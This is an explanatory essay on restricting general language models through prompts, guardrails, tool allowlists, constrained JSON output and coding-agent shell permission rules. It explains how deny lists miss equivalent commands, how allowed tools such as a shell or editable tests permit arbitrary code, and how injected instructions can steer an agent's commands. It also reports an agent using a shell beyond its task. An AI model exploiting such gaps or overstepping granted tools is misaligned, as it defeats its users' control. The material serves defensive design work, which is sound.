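# Restricting what a general AI model can do through its tools, outputs and access rules

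## How a general model is turned into a limited service

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these networks on huge, varied collections of text. The result is a general model, which can attempt many tasks nobody listed in advance, from translating a letter to finding the bug in a program. Most businesses want much less. An airline might want a chatbot that answers questions about luggage, and a clinic might want a program that turns dictated notes into a form. Few companies have the data and expertise to train a separate model for each job, so businesses commonly rent a general model and restrict it.

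The company that builds a product on a general model is called the deployer, and it may or may not also be the model's developer. It may write instructions that confine the model to one subject, let the model use only certain tools, force its replies into a fixed format, cap the computing it spends on an answer, or open some features only to some customers. The deployer usually wants a specified service, which is a system that does a stated set of tasks and nothing else. These restrictions often produce a system that behaves like one. How much more the system could still do, and for whom, depends a lot on where in the system the restrictions sit.

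### Two orders of building

An engineer who builds a specialised system starts from the task. To make a spam filter, she collects emails, labels the spam, trains a classifier on the labels and measures its error rate on new emails. The filter may classify emails badly, but it cannot give tax advice, because it was trained only to detect spam and its only output is a score.

The deployer of a general model starts with a large set of abilities that nobody has fully listed, and removes some of them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that people may never be able to determine the complete set of capabilities of an advanced AI system. A list of forbidden uses is therefore a weak control, because it covers only what its writer thought of. A list of permitted uses works better, provided that a program can recognise them. This is easy for tools, which have names, but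 hard for subjects of conversation.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest picture of AI as a set of limited services, though it predates today's chatbots. Drexler proposed that very capable AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services" rather than the single agent pursuing its own goals that is commonly assumed. Many systems would each do a bounded task and call on narrower systems for parts of it. Together they could do almost everything people want done, including building new services. Drexler starts from a behaviour and asks how to implement it. In his main example, translation, the system takes in text and returns text, and its job is then finished. A good translator may need deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but Drexler thought this harmless because training for the task directs all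 of that knowledge towards translating. Abilities far from the task, such as steering a vehicle, would be "reliably absent", and a stable product with one purpose is well suited to thorough testing before release.

If a restricted general model counts as one of Drexler's services, his reasons for calm apply to it too. From outside, a general model instructed to translate looks just like his translator. But he argued that a service lacks abilities its task does not need because developers train it for that one task, under pressure to reduce its size and running cost. A general model's training rewards breadth, and later instructions do not change its weights (the numbers that training sets). Drexler also argued that designers can constrain a system, whatever goes on inside it, by controlling the information and resources that reach it. That argument applies to a general model as well as to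 a spam filter.

### One request, from the customer to the database

Suppose a supermarket's phone app has a recipe assistant built on a general model that can also write good software. A customer asks what they can cook quickly with leeks and two eggs.

The supermarket's server first adds a system prompt before the customer's question, telling the model to help with cooking and decline everything else. The model processes these instructions as text along with the question, and they change which reply it is likely to write. They influence only the model's choices. A prompt can also add to what a model can do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the example of a model with no hacking skill that may gain some because its prompt contains the documentation for hacking software. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine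 the whole system, including prompts and attached databases. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of AI agents, separates the choice of what text a model receives from policy enforcement and run-time limits, because a model with well-prepared context can still take an unauthorised action.

The question may also pass through an input check, a guardrail that runs before the model does. A guardrail is a program outside the model that inspects a message and stops it if it looks off-topic or dangerous. If that program is itself a model that looks for requests in a forbidden area, it is called a safety classifier. When the input check stops a message, the model never runs. The check judges each message only once, so it cannot correct a mistake later.

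The next restriction lies in the model's weights and applies when the model runs. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, which again affects the model's choices. More rarely, they try to remove an ability altogether by changing the training or the weights.

A recipe app might need its answer as data, with fields for the title, ingredients and time in minutes. Under constrained decoding, the software that serves the model blocks every token that would break the required format. This removes options that a system prompt would only discourage. The model can no longer reply with a loose essay, but it can still put any text in the title field.

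To find out whether the shop has leeks, the model writes a request for a tool, and ordinary software either carries it out or doesn't. If the supermarket's tool allowlist contains only a stock lookup and a shopping list, the software won't carry out a request to send an email, whatever led the model to write it. The allowlist limits what the model's choices can affect. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) discusses this in terms of affordances, the resources and opportunities a system has for acting on the world, such as internet access or the means to run code. It adds that when a task requires a particular affordance, permissions can still narrow the actions it allows.

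The number of tools on an allowlist is a poor measure of how much it permits. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a risk framework for AI agents, recommends looking at the actions each tool makes possible. It gives the example of a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that lets an agent both commit code and read other people's proposed changes. Universal tools such as a command shell, a code interpreter or a web browser can each do the work of many others. An allowlist whose only entry is a shell may permit nearly anything, and the deployer then has to rely on a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files, network and resources that a program can reach.

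An output check may inspect the model's reply and block it before the customer sees it. Account permissions are the last restriction. The assistant should be able to open only that customer's shopping list, even if all the earlier restrictions have failed. This works as long as the assistant uses the customer's login and not a supermarket login with access to every account. Accounts can also determine how much of the model's ability a person can use, which is called customer gating.

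Restrictions on a model's choices work most of the time, but how often they work has to be measured. Restrictions on the effects of those choices are about as dependable as the ordinary software that enforces them, which is often very dependable, but they cover only the effects that pass through that software. The supermarket's database permissions, for example, can't prevent harm that comes from what a person does after reading the model's text.

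### Three answers to "can it write software?"

A deployed system's normal behaviour is what it does when people use it in ordinary ways. A recipe assistant, for example, gives customers dinner ideas and politely refuses the occasional request for a Python script, so its normal behaviour does not include writing software.

Reachable capability is what someone could get the deployed system to do through its interface, given skill, time and money. A persistent customer who knows how such models respond may well get a supermarket's chat assistant to write a working script, but no customer can get it to run the script on the supermarket's servers, because it has no tool that runs code.

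A model's latent capability is what its weights could support if every restriction around them were removed. Without the prompt, the checks and the format, and with a code interpreter connected, the same weights make a programmer's assistant. The supermarket's work on the app did not change this capability. Sharkey and colleagues make the same point about "absolute capabilities", which stay constant as a system's affordances grow or shrink. On their account, a model in cold storage keeps the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, although it cannot chat with anyone until somebody loads it. They use "reachable" in a slightly different sense, to include whatever a system could do after obtaining further means for itself, as when GPT-4, which is bad at adding six-digit numbers, browses to an online calculator. In a restricted product, the user's efforts to extend what the system can do are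 usually a more pressing concern than the system's own.

We learn little from a refusal about what a model can do in either of the deeper senses. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a machine-learning system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By that definition, an assistant that declines to write a script may still be able to write one.

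### What a test can establish

If the supermarket reviews 10,000 conversations and finds no software in any of them, a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of samples) puts the true rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence about ordinary customers, but it has almost no bearing on a customer who sets out to get software, because that person's messages need not resemble a random draw from the other 10,000.

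Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success on a test proves a model has an ability, while failure is weak evidence that it lacks it. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model correctly answers 60% of a set of security questions, one can expect about 60% on further questions from the same set. But real tasks don't come from that set, and there is no principled way to tell whether the testers got the model's best performance.

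Elicitation is the effort to find the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, describes it as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks. Elicitation can greatly change results. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in one benchmark. When a project named Naptime put different software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

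Newer models show the same effect. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games until OpenAI let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the same benchmark with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning in a similar way. The higher score also cost less ($19,000 against $26,000).

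Giving a model more tokens can also improve its results. The AI Security Institute found that since November 2025 the newest models have made productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens on hacking tasks, where earlier models had mostly stalled. The Decoder, a news site, reported from the institute's research that extra tokens helped most where a model could check its own work, for instance by running code, and did nothing on a medical benchmark. All of these testers controlled the software around the model, which a supermarket's customer does not, so their figures are better evidence of latent capability than of what that customer could get the model to do.

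Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse by people, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to do a forbidden task, and that a company can give its testers access customers won't have, such as a version of the model without refusal training or permission to train it further on the task. If the testers still fail, customers probably will too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and testers lose their advantage if someone steals the weights.

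A limit can also be set without testing. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes a model's abilities as a region in space. Elicitation expands the part that tests have demonstrated, and evaluators can report the gap between that part and an outer boundary. Failed attempts cannot establish that boundary. For a deployed service, it would have to come from how the service is built. For example, an assistant cannot run code if it has no tool for doing so.

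For any restriction, one can ask what it limits, whom it works against, and what it assumes. The supermarket's tool allowlist limits what the assistant can do to the shop's systems. It works against skilled customers as well as careless ones, provided that the enforcing software has no flaws that let people get around it and that none of the listed tools can be used to do almost anything. The system prompt limits the subjects people see the assistant discuss. It works only against customers who don't push, on the assumption that few will. Companies find the question about assumptions easiest to skip. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers answer it in writing. Developers would have to defend their assumptions that they have considered all the relevant threats, that their test tasks properly represent real ones, and that they tried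 hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Under such a rule, a supermarket that advertised an assistant unable to write software would have to show how hard it had tried to get the assistant to do so.

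## Structured outputs: a model that may only write valid JSON

A forced format is the easiest restriction on the supermarket's recipe assistant to enforce completely, because a program can check it while the model writes. The format is usually JSON, a plain-text notation for data in which each field has a name and a value. The deployer writes a schema that lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold, and the software that runs the model makes every reply follow it. Developers call this structured output. They use it mainly so that other programs can read the replies without failing on a missing bracket, and it works very well for that. Whether it also limits what people can get out of the service depends almost entirely on the schema.

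### How the software blocks a token

Suppose an app needs to know whether a recipe is vegetarian, and the schema has one field whose value must be "yes" or "no". Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into an automaton. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of an automaton as a finite set of states, an alphabet, a rule giving the next state for each state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states in which the text may end. Each state records, in effect, how far the reply has got. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) uses a toy automaton that accepts one *a*, then any mixture of *b*s and *c*s, then one *d*, then any number of *e*s. After the *d*, the text can only continue with an *e* or stop.

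Because a token often holds several characters, the software also has to work out which whole tokens the automaton can follow from each state. Then, at every step, the model runs a forward pass and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The software looks up the permitted tokens for the current state, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up what is left until it adds to one:

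q(t | h) = p(t | h) / α(h) if t is in A(h), and 0 otherwise

Here h is the prompt plus everything written so far, p is the model's own probability for token t, and A(h) is the set of permitted tokens. The divisor α(h) is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass. The software draws a token from q, moves the automaton to its next state and repeats until the reply may end.

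Suppose the next word of the reply must be "yes" or "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.02, with the other 0.92 spread over words that would begin a sentence. The feasible mass, which is the total probability of the allowed words, is 0.08. Dividing by 0.08 raises "yes" to 0.75 and "no" to 0.25, and all other words get a probability of zero.

This procedure assumes that the model writes text from left to right. Diffusion language models, a newer type, fill in many positions at once, so checking each position separately is not enough. Dang and Ermon give the example of a format that accepts only numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is acceptable in either position, but a model that fills the two positions independently may write "..". Their algorithm samples from the automaton as a whole, and it raised one diffusion model's accuracy on a test of function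 calls from 63.9% to 71.5%.

### What a grammar can rule out

Software of this kind is sound if every finished reply satisfies the constraint, and complete if it allows every reply that satisfies the constraint. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that blocks everything is sound. To be both sound and complete, the software must decide at each step whether the text so far can still become a valid reply, and how hard that is depends on the constraint.

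Regular constraints are those that a finite automaton can check. They can require a date, a phone number, a label from a list or a number within a range, or they can ban certain words. A word ban blocks specific spellings but not synonyms. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot match brackets nested to any depth. Context-free grammars can, so they can describe nested JSON objects and most programming language syntax. Dang and Ermon report that, among the common tools, Outlines uses regular expressions, while XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars.

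Neither class can express a rule such as "this program never adds a number to a list". Such constraints are semantic, because they concern what the text means. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool for enforcing them and illustrates it with the task of writing a sum of odd whole numbers whose total is even. If the model has written "1+2", the tool blocks a plus sign, because that would make the even number 2 a term in the sum. It permits another 2, because the text could still become "1+221".

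ChopChop does this by reasoning about every program that the unfinished text could turn into. No algorithm can always determine whether any of those programs is acceptable, even when checking a single finished program is easy, so ChopChop's users supply functions that may only approximate the answer. Nagy and colleagues tested it on type safety, in a subset of TypeScript, and on rewriting a program into an equivalent one. Models produced acceptable programs more often with ChopChop than with no constraint or a purely syntactic one. Semantic constraints can therefore enforce properties of code beyond its syntax, but they need a formal definition of what is acceptable, and nobody has one for a good recipe or harmless advice.

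### How much a format lets through

Counting the replies a schema permits is one way to measure how far it narrows a service. A reply that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits of information, so one field with 16 permitted values can carry 4 bits. A list of 100 such fields can carry 400 bits, enough for a short sentence of 80 characters at 5 bits each (32 symbols, which covers the alphabet and a little punctuation).

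| What the schema permits | Possible replies | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no label | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 categories | 16 | 4 bits |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| Exactly eight letters | about 209 billion | about 38 bits |
| 100 fields with 16 categories each | 16¹⁰⁰ | 400 bits |
| 1,000 characters from a set of 32 | 32¹⁰⁰⁰ | 5,000 bits |

A text field with no length limit can hold an essay, a program or a poem, as long as the software puts it in quotation marks and escapes any special characters. The supermarket's recipe schema had such a field for the title, and a schema like that changes only the format of what the model writes.

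Many schemas in ordinary use leave room for arbitrary content. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, has an example schema for calendar events with three fields (a name, a date and a list of participants), all of which accept any text. Another, for generating web pages, restricts each element to one of six types, such as a button or a form, but each element also has a label and a set of attributes that may contain anything, and elements can nest inside one another. A weather example restricts the unit to Fahrenheit or Celsius, which is one bit, and leaves the location open. Its temperature field must lie between −130 and 130, but a JSON number may have many digits after the decimal point unless the schema also fixes the precision.

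Deployers can build a narrow service with OpenAI's feature, which supports lists of permitted values (up to 1,000 across a schema), patterns for text, ranges for numbers and a maximum length for lists. The maximum length is important because without it a list can carry any amount of information, even if each field allows only 16 values. Of these limits, OpenAI supports only the lists of permitted values for models that the deployer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples.

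The bit count applies to one reply, so 400 replies from a yes/no service can carry as much information as the list of 100 categories. The extra capacity is of little use to a customer when the deployer has fixed the question, as with "is this recipe vegetarian?", but it is more useful when the customer can write any question. The count also measures information, not consequences, so a one-bit reply can be enough to lose money if a "yes" releases a refund.

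A tight schema reduces the model's reachable capability but leaves its latent capability unchanged. The limit applies even to skilled customers, because when a schema permits only two answers, no wording of the question can produce a third.

### A valid payment for the wrong amount

Suppose a company uses a model to turn invoices into payment requests. The schema requires a supplier, an amount, a currency and a due date. An invoice for €1,480 comes in and the model writes a request for €14,800. The request is valid despite the wrong amount, because every field is present, the amount is a number, and the currency is one the schema allows.

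A maximum of €5,000 in the schema would have stopped that error, but not a request for €1,840 with two digits swapped. A tighter constraint could require the amount to equal the invoice total, but the software would already need to have the total to enforce this, and it could then fill in the amount without the model. Deployers use models for the values that other software doesn't have, and checking the format of those values doesn't show whether they are correct.

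A request can also be valid and correct without being permitted. The amount may match the invoice, but the employee who uploaded the invoice may have no authority to pay that supplier. To catch this, a separate check outside the model must compare the request with the company's rules.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, describes the worrying case as "wrong answer, valid schema". It argues that the problem is worst for models with under 3 billion parameters, because such a model may need to write down its intermediate steps, and a rigid schema pushes those steps into field names, quotation marks and brackets designed for other software.

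Some wrong answers come from the schema. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, and may make up values if the input has nothing to do with it. A customer who types a song lyric into the calendar service may get back an event with a date and a guest list. The yes/no schema for vegetarian recipes has the same flaw, since it gives the model no way to answer that the ingredients are unclear. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases. Adding a third permitted value to the recipe schema, such as "unclear", removes the need to guess and adds about half a bit to the answer.

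### What the format costs in accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether enforcing a format makes models worse at the task. Reddy and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 that found accuracy 10 to 30% lower under hard constraints. They tried to separate the effect of mentioning a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave competition mathematics problems to six open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each model with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described the JSON schema, and with that second prompt plus enforcement of the schema. The largest model got 76.0% right with the plain prompt, 70.8% with the schema described and 47.6% with the schema enforced. Across all six models, describing the schema lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points.

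They trace the loss to the feasible mass, α. When α is close to one, the scaling barely changes the model's probabilities. When it is close to zero, the software is picking from options to which the model gave little probability, and the distortion at each step, log(1/α), adds up over the reply. In one of their examples, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, using a schema with a single answer field. Without the constraint, the model would start with a word such as "Ok", so the opening bracket of the JSON had almost no probability. Under the constraint, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14, the value of x.

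Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *GrammarRL*. The software allows any token after which the text can still end validly, regardless of how probable those valid endings are. In their illustration, a model gives the highest probabilities to "great" and "huge", but the grammar blocks both. The next most probable word, narrowly, is "real", and the model ends up with "real disaster" when the correct output was "major success". Ideally, the method would compare complete valid replies, but there are far too many to add up their probabilities.

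*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes most of the performance loss to asking for a format rather than enforcing it. The study tested ten models on mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the reasoning tasks, asking six open-weight models for a format lowered their scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by only 1.6 more. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a statistically significant change, 36 showed it from the request alone. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no average loss when asked for a format. With enforcement on, however, GPT-5.4 nano's score fell by 15.9 points, almost entirely in formats other than JSON. All of the commercial models in the study were low-cost versions, so the results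 provide little direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Other results suggest that the effect varies widely from model to model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a JSON grammar lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, on the same task with the same schema. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that one weak model never produced correct JSON until the software enforced the schema, and then succeeded 75% of the time. For Hermes-4-405B, a much larger model, enforcement lowered the first-attempt success rate from 92.5% to 35.0%.

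*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that enforcing a format does no harm if the prompt and any earlier reasoning are the same with and without enforcement, and a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. The proof uses the feasible mass, which is the total probability the model gives at each step to tokens the format allows. If the correct reply fits the format, its probability under enforcement is its original probability divided by the product of the feasible masses at each step of the reply. Each mass is at most one, so enforcement cannot make the correct reply less likely. For example, if a reply has probability 0.30 and the product is 0.8, its probability rises to 0.375.

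That last condition explains much of the disagreement. Suppose an unconstrained model gives 100 replies, of which 90 are in prose, with 70 right, and ten are bare JSON, with five right. A person reading them would mark 75 as correct, while a program that accepts only JSON would mark five. If the format is then enforced and JSON replies are right as often as before, about 50 of the 100 will be correct. The reader's count falls by 25 and the program's rises by 45. Lee and colleagues mark more like the reader, because when a reply didn't parse, they looked for the answer in it by other means. The program's count is the one that matters to a deployer whose software reads the replies, but the reader's count is a better guide to what the model can do.

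Where the model reasons probably also matters. The prompts in *The Format Tax* let a model work through the problem inside the format, whereas the single-field schema in Reddy and colleagues' example left no room for reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models and found that, with the same prompt and format, the models did as well or better when the schema was enforced. Most of the gain came from ruling out impossible answers. For example, when a model had to join the last letters of eight names, the schema accepted only eight-letter answers. Constraints like that improved results by up to 17.4%. The easiest way for a deployer to improve results may therefore also be the one that limits the service most.

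A model can also be trained to work under a grammar. Tuccio and colleagues did this with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, without giving them correct answers to learn from. The model being trained writes several replies that all fit the grammar, and a frozen copy of the original scores each one on how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. The second score is needed because the first alone tends to favour bland replies that drop information. On translation into sign-language notation, classification of research papers and finding names in text, the trained models beat the originals by 9.8 points on average, with the grammar enforced in both cases. The training adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the model can still write outside the format.

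### Reasoning first, and the channel it opens

Lee, Reddy, Nguyen and their colleagues disagree about the cause of the losses, but they all recover most of the accuracy by letting the model write freely before the format applies. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the JSON with the draft in its context. The draft makes the brackets and field names probable, so the feasible mass is high and the scaling does little damage. On school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion. On the competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a draft got 38.2%, while an 8-billion-parameter model without one got 28.6%.

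In the method from *Thinking Before Constraining*, the model writes without constraints until it produces a trigger token, and the software then enforces the schema for the rest of the reply. Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% on the word problems when the whole reply, including the reasoning, had to be JSON, and 77.9% when it could reason first. Gemma 2 9B, whose score the JSON requirement had not lowered, gained less than three points. If the trigger is an opening bracket, a bracket in the reasoning can switch the format on too early. Nguyen and colleagues nearly eliminated this problem by using only the end-of-text token as the trigger.

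Intermediate text helps partly because it gives the model more computation before it commits to an answer. Leaving that text outside the required format also helps, because a format that covers the reasoning blocks sound reasoning that breaks the syntax.

If a deployer chose the format to restrict the model, letting it reason before it answers undoes part of that restriction, because the reasoning is free text. A common version adds a field called "reason" to the schema, ahead of the answer. The order matters because OpenAI's models write fields in the order the schema lists them. The reply is still valid JSON, but the new field accepts any text, so a yes/no label with a reason attached can carry as much as a chatbot's reply.

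If the supermarket's server sends only the label to the phone, not the reasoning, the customer still receives one bit. The restriction has then moved from the model's output to the server's code, and it holds as long as the text has no other way out, such as a debugging screen or a second model that reads the full reply and writes to the customer. Showing customers the reasoning can be useful because they can see why a recipe failed the test, but it gives up the limit on content.

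The format guarantee also comes to depend on the model ending its reasoning. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), which has models mark up passages of text, applies its constraint only after the marker that ends the reasoning. A model that runs out of tokens while still reasoning leaves an empty answer. Some models can also skip the reasoning and answer at once, and software waiting for the end marker would then leave the entire answer unconstrained. To prevent this, the paper restricts the first token to either the marker that opens the reasoning or the beginning of a valid answer.

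### When the reply does not fit the schema

The companies that sell structured output describe exceptions to it. According to OpenAI's 2024 launch post, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a reply is guaranteed to match the schema only if the model doesn't refuse and nothing interrupts the reply. A refusal arrives in a separate field, which the deployer's program has to check. OpenAI built in this exception so that a model can still turn down an unsafe request when the schema has no place for a refusal. Researchers have found that forced formats can weaken the refusals a model learned in training.

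The refusal field holds ordinary text in which the model explains why it is declining, so even a service restricted to yes/no answers has a second output with no schema. A careful deployer discards the explanation and shows a fixed message instead.

Interruptions are more common. A reply stops when it reaches the token limit, and OpenAI's content filter can stop one partway through. *Troubleshooting structured output generation*, a help page from Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, lists the results as unclosed strings, JSON that breaks off, and sometimes long runs of blank lines. Half a JSON object usually fails to parse, so the deployer's software detects the error. OpenAI still offers an older setting, JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but not any particular schema. The deployer must also ask for JSON in the prompt, because otherwise the model may write only spaces until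 it reaches the limit.

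## Coding agents with lists of permitted shell commands

The payment request for €14,800 was valid JSON, and it could do damage only because other software acted on it. Coding agents constantly rely on the same step. The model works on a software project by writing commands, and the program around it runs them on the user's computer and returns the results. The commands go to a shell, the program that runs what a person types into a terminal window. Examples of coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with models from several companies.

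Shell commands can delete a user's work, so all three agents let users write rules that allow a command, deny it, or make the agent ask before running it. How well these rules work depends on whether they list permitted or forbidden commands, and on how much a permitted program can do.

### Allow, deny or ask

A rule in Claude Code is a pattern for the text of a command. For example, the asterisk in `git log *` stands for any text, so the rule covers any command that begins with `git log`, which shows a project's history. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program around the model enforces these rules, so nothing in the prompt can change them.

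OpenAI's *Rules*, which covers a Codex feature marked as experimental, and OpenCode's *Permissions* describe much the same arrangement. Codex and OpenCode differ in what happens when rules conflict and when no rule applies.

| Agent | If several rules match | If none of the user's rules match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow | Usually a person or an automated judge decides; built-in read-only commands simply run |
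| Codex | The strictest rule wins | The command runs in a sandbox, and a separate setting decides when Codex must ask |
| OpenCode | The last matching rule wins | The command runs, because the default policy allows nearly everything |

A list copied from one agent to another may permit more than the user intended. In OpenCode, a broad allow rule at the end of the list cancels the deny rules above it, unless an organisation has set a separate policy that overrides the whole list. In Claude Code, the deny rules would still apply. In Codex, an allow rule lets the agent run the command outside the sandbox without asking the user.

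One line of shell text can hold several commands, so the agents also have to split it. Claude Code splits a line at the symbols that join commands. It runs the line without a prompt only if every part is permitted, and blocks the whole line if any part is denied. It asks the user about lines it can't parse, and always about lines longer than 10,000 characters. Codex splits a script only if it consists of ordinary words and simple joining symbols. It treats anything more complicated as one command and applies the rules to the whole. This is cautious for allow rules, because permission for one command in the script doesn't extend to the others. It is less cautious for rules that forbid commands, because they no longer apply to the individual commands inside the script, so the sandbox has to contain those commands.

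Anthropic acknowledges that a deny rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules that try to limit a command's arguments are also fragile. For example, a rule meant to restrict a download program to one website misses many other ways of writing the same request.

### Who answers when the agent asks

The agent asks the user to approve any command the lists don't cover, and the user may not read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe commands, which a careful reader would also approve. But Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers swapped a dangerous command into each coding session and presented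 it as a routine request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

In the same study, an automated judge caught 89% of the dangerous commands. The judge is a separate classifier model that reviews actions in the user's place, and Anthropic has made it the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. OpenAI offers a similar option in Codex, where a reviewer agent handles eligible approval prompts, but the user is still the default reviewer.

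Anthropic was testing its own product, and its researchers chose the commands behind the 89% figure. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that the judge is very likely better than a tired person. But it lets through about one planted command in nine, which is a poor rate against someone who can keep trying.

### Counting the lines in a file

A coding agent can count the lines in a file called notes.txt in many ways. The usual command is `wc -l notes.txt`. The text-search command `grep -c "" notes.txt` gives the same answer, or one more if the last line lacks a line break. Another program prints the file with numbered lines, so the last number is the answer. The agent can also use a one-line Python or Perl script, or write a program in any language installed on the machine. If it has a browser, it could paste the text into a website that counts lines.

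A user can permit line counting by putting just one of these commands on an allow list, but forbidding it would require a deny list of all of them, including programs that nobody has written yet. Forgetting a command on an allow list is inconvenient, whereas forgetting one on a deny list leaves the forbidden action possible.

A program on an allow list may do far more than the user had in mind. For example, Claude Code runs `find`, which searches for files, without asking, unless the command uses an option that deletes files or starts other programs. This works because Anthropic's engineers knew about those options and wrote a special case for them. A user who adds a less familiar program to the list has to know its options equally well.

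No special case would help with universal tools, because their whole purpose is to run whatever they are given. A shell can start any program on the computer, and a code interpreter such as Python runs any instructions written in its language. A browser can reach services across the web, some of which run code for visitors.

Permission to run a narrow command can let an agent run any code when combined with its other permissions. For example, an agent that may both edit and run a project's tests can put any code in them and then run it. The rules for OpenCode's built-in `explore` agent deny everything except reading, searching, fetching web pages and using the shell. The agent can't use the editing tool, but shell commands can also edit files.

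Agents also use these tools when they don't need them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, including a shell and separate tools for reading and writing files. On a task that needed only the file tools, the agent used the shell in four of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but nobody was attacking the agent on this task, so this was its normal behaviour. Goel tried to fix this with a tool allowlist.

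### What Rice's theorem rules out

No checker that works out what a command does, instead of comparing its text with patterns, can be right about every program. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The reasoning is short. Suppose a checker could always tell, from a program's text, whether running it would delete a file. Take any program P that deletes nothing, and write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P finishes. So the checker would also tell us whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program. (Rice's own theorem concerns the results that programs compute, but the same argument covers effects such as deleting files.)

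Permitting Python while blocking only the harmful scripts is difficult, partly because a script may not determine which file to open until it is running.

We can still check some individual programs despite the theorem. For example, anyone who knows `wc` can see what `wc -l notes.txt` will do. A checker can also refuse or ask whenever it can't tell whether a program is forbidden. It will then never approve a forbidden program, but it will turn away some harmless ones. Claude Code does something like this when it can't parse a command.

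The theorem also does not apply to a language that is narrow enough. For example, an agent might be allowed to write only three kinds of command, which count the lines of a file, list a folder and show the project's history. File names must come from the project folder, and the language has no variables, no loops and no way to start another program. Software can check every command in this language completely, provided the three programs behind it work as expected. However, an agent limited to these commands cannot do most of a programmer's work.

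Finally, the theorem concerns predictions made from the text. An operating system can refuse when a program tries to delete a file, so it doesn't need to predict whether the program will try.

### How 1,709 deny lists held up

Deny lists fail mostly because the people who write them leave things out, and less often because of Rice's theorem. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how often these omissions happen. They focused on deny lists because they think the allow and ask lists give little protection. They cite an earlier Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of requests, and conclude that the ask list works almost like a second allow list.

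The study assumes an attacker who has planted instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, and can thereby dictate which commands the agent proposes. The attacker also knows the deny list, which is realistic because many projects publish theirs with their code. The study therefore concerns what an agent can be made to do, and provides little evidence about what it does in ordinary use.

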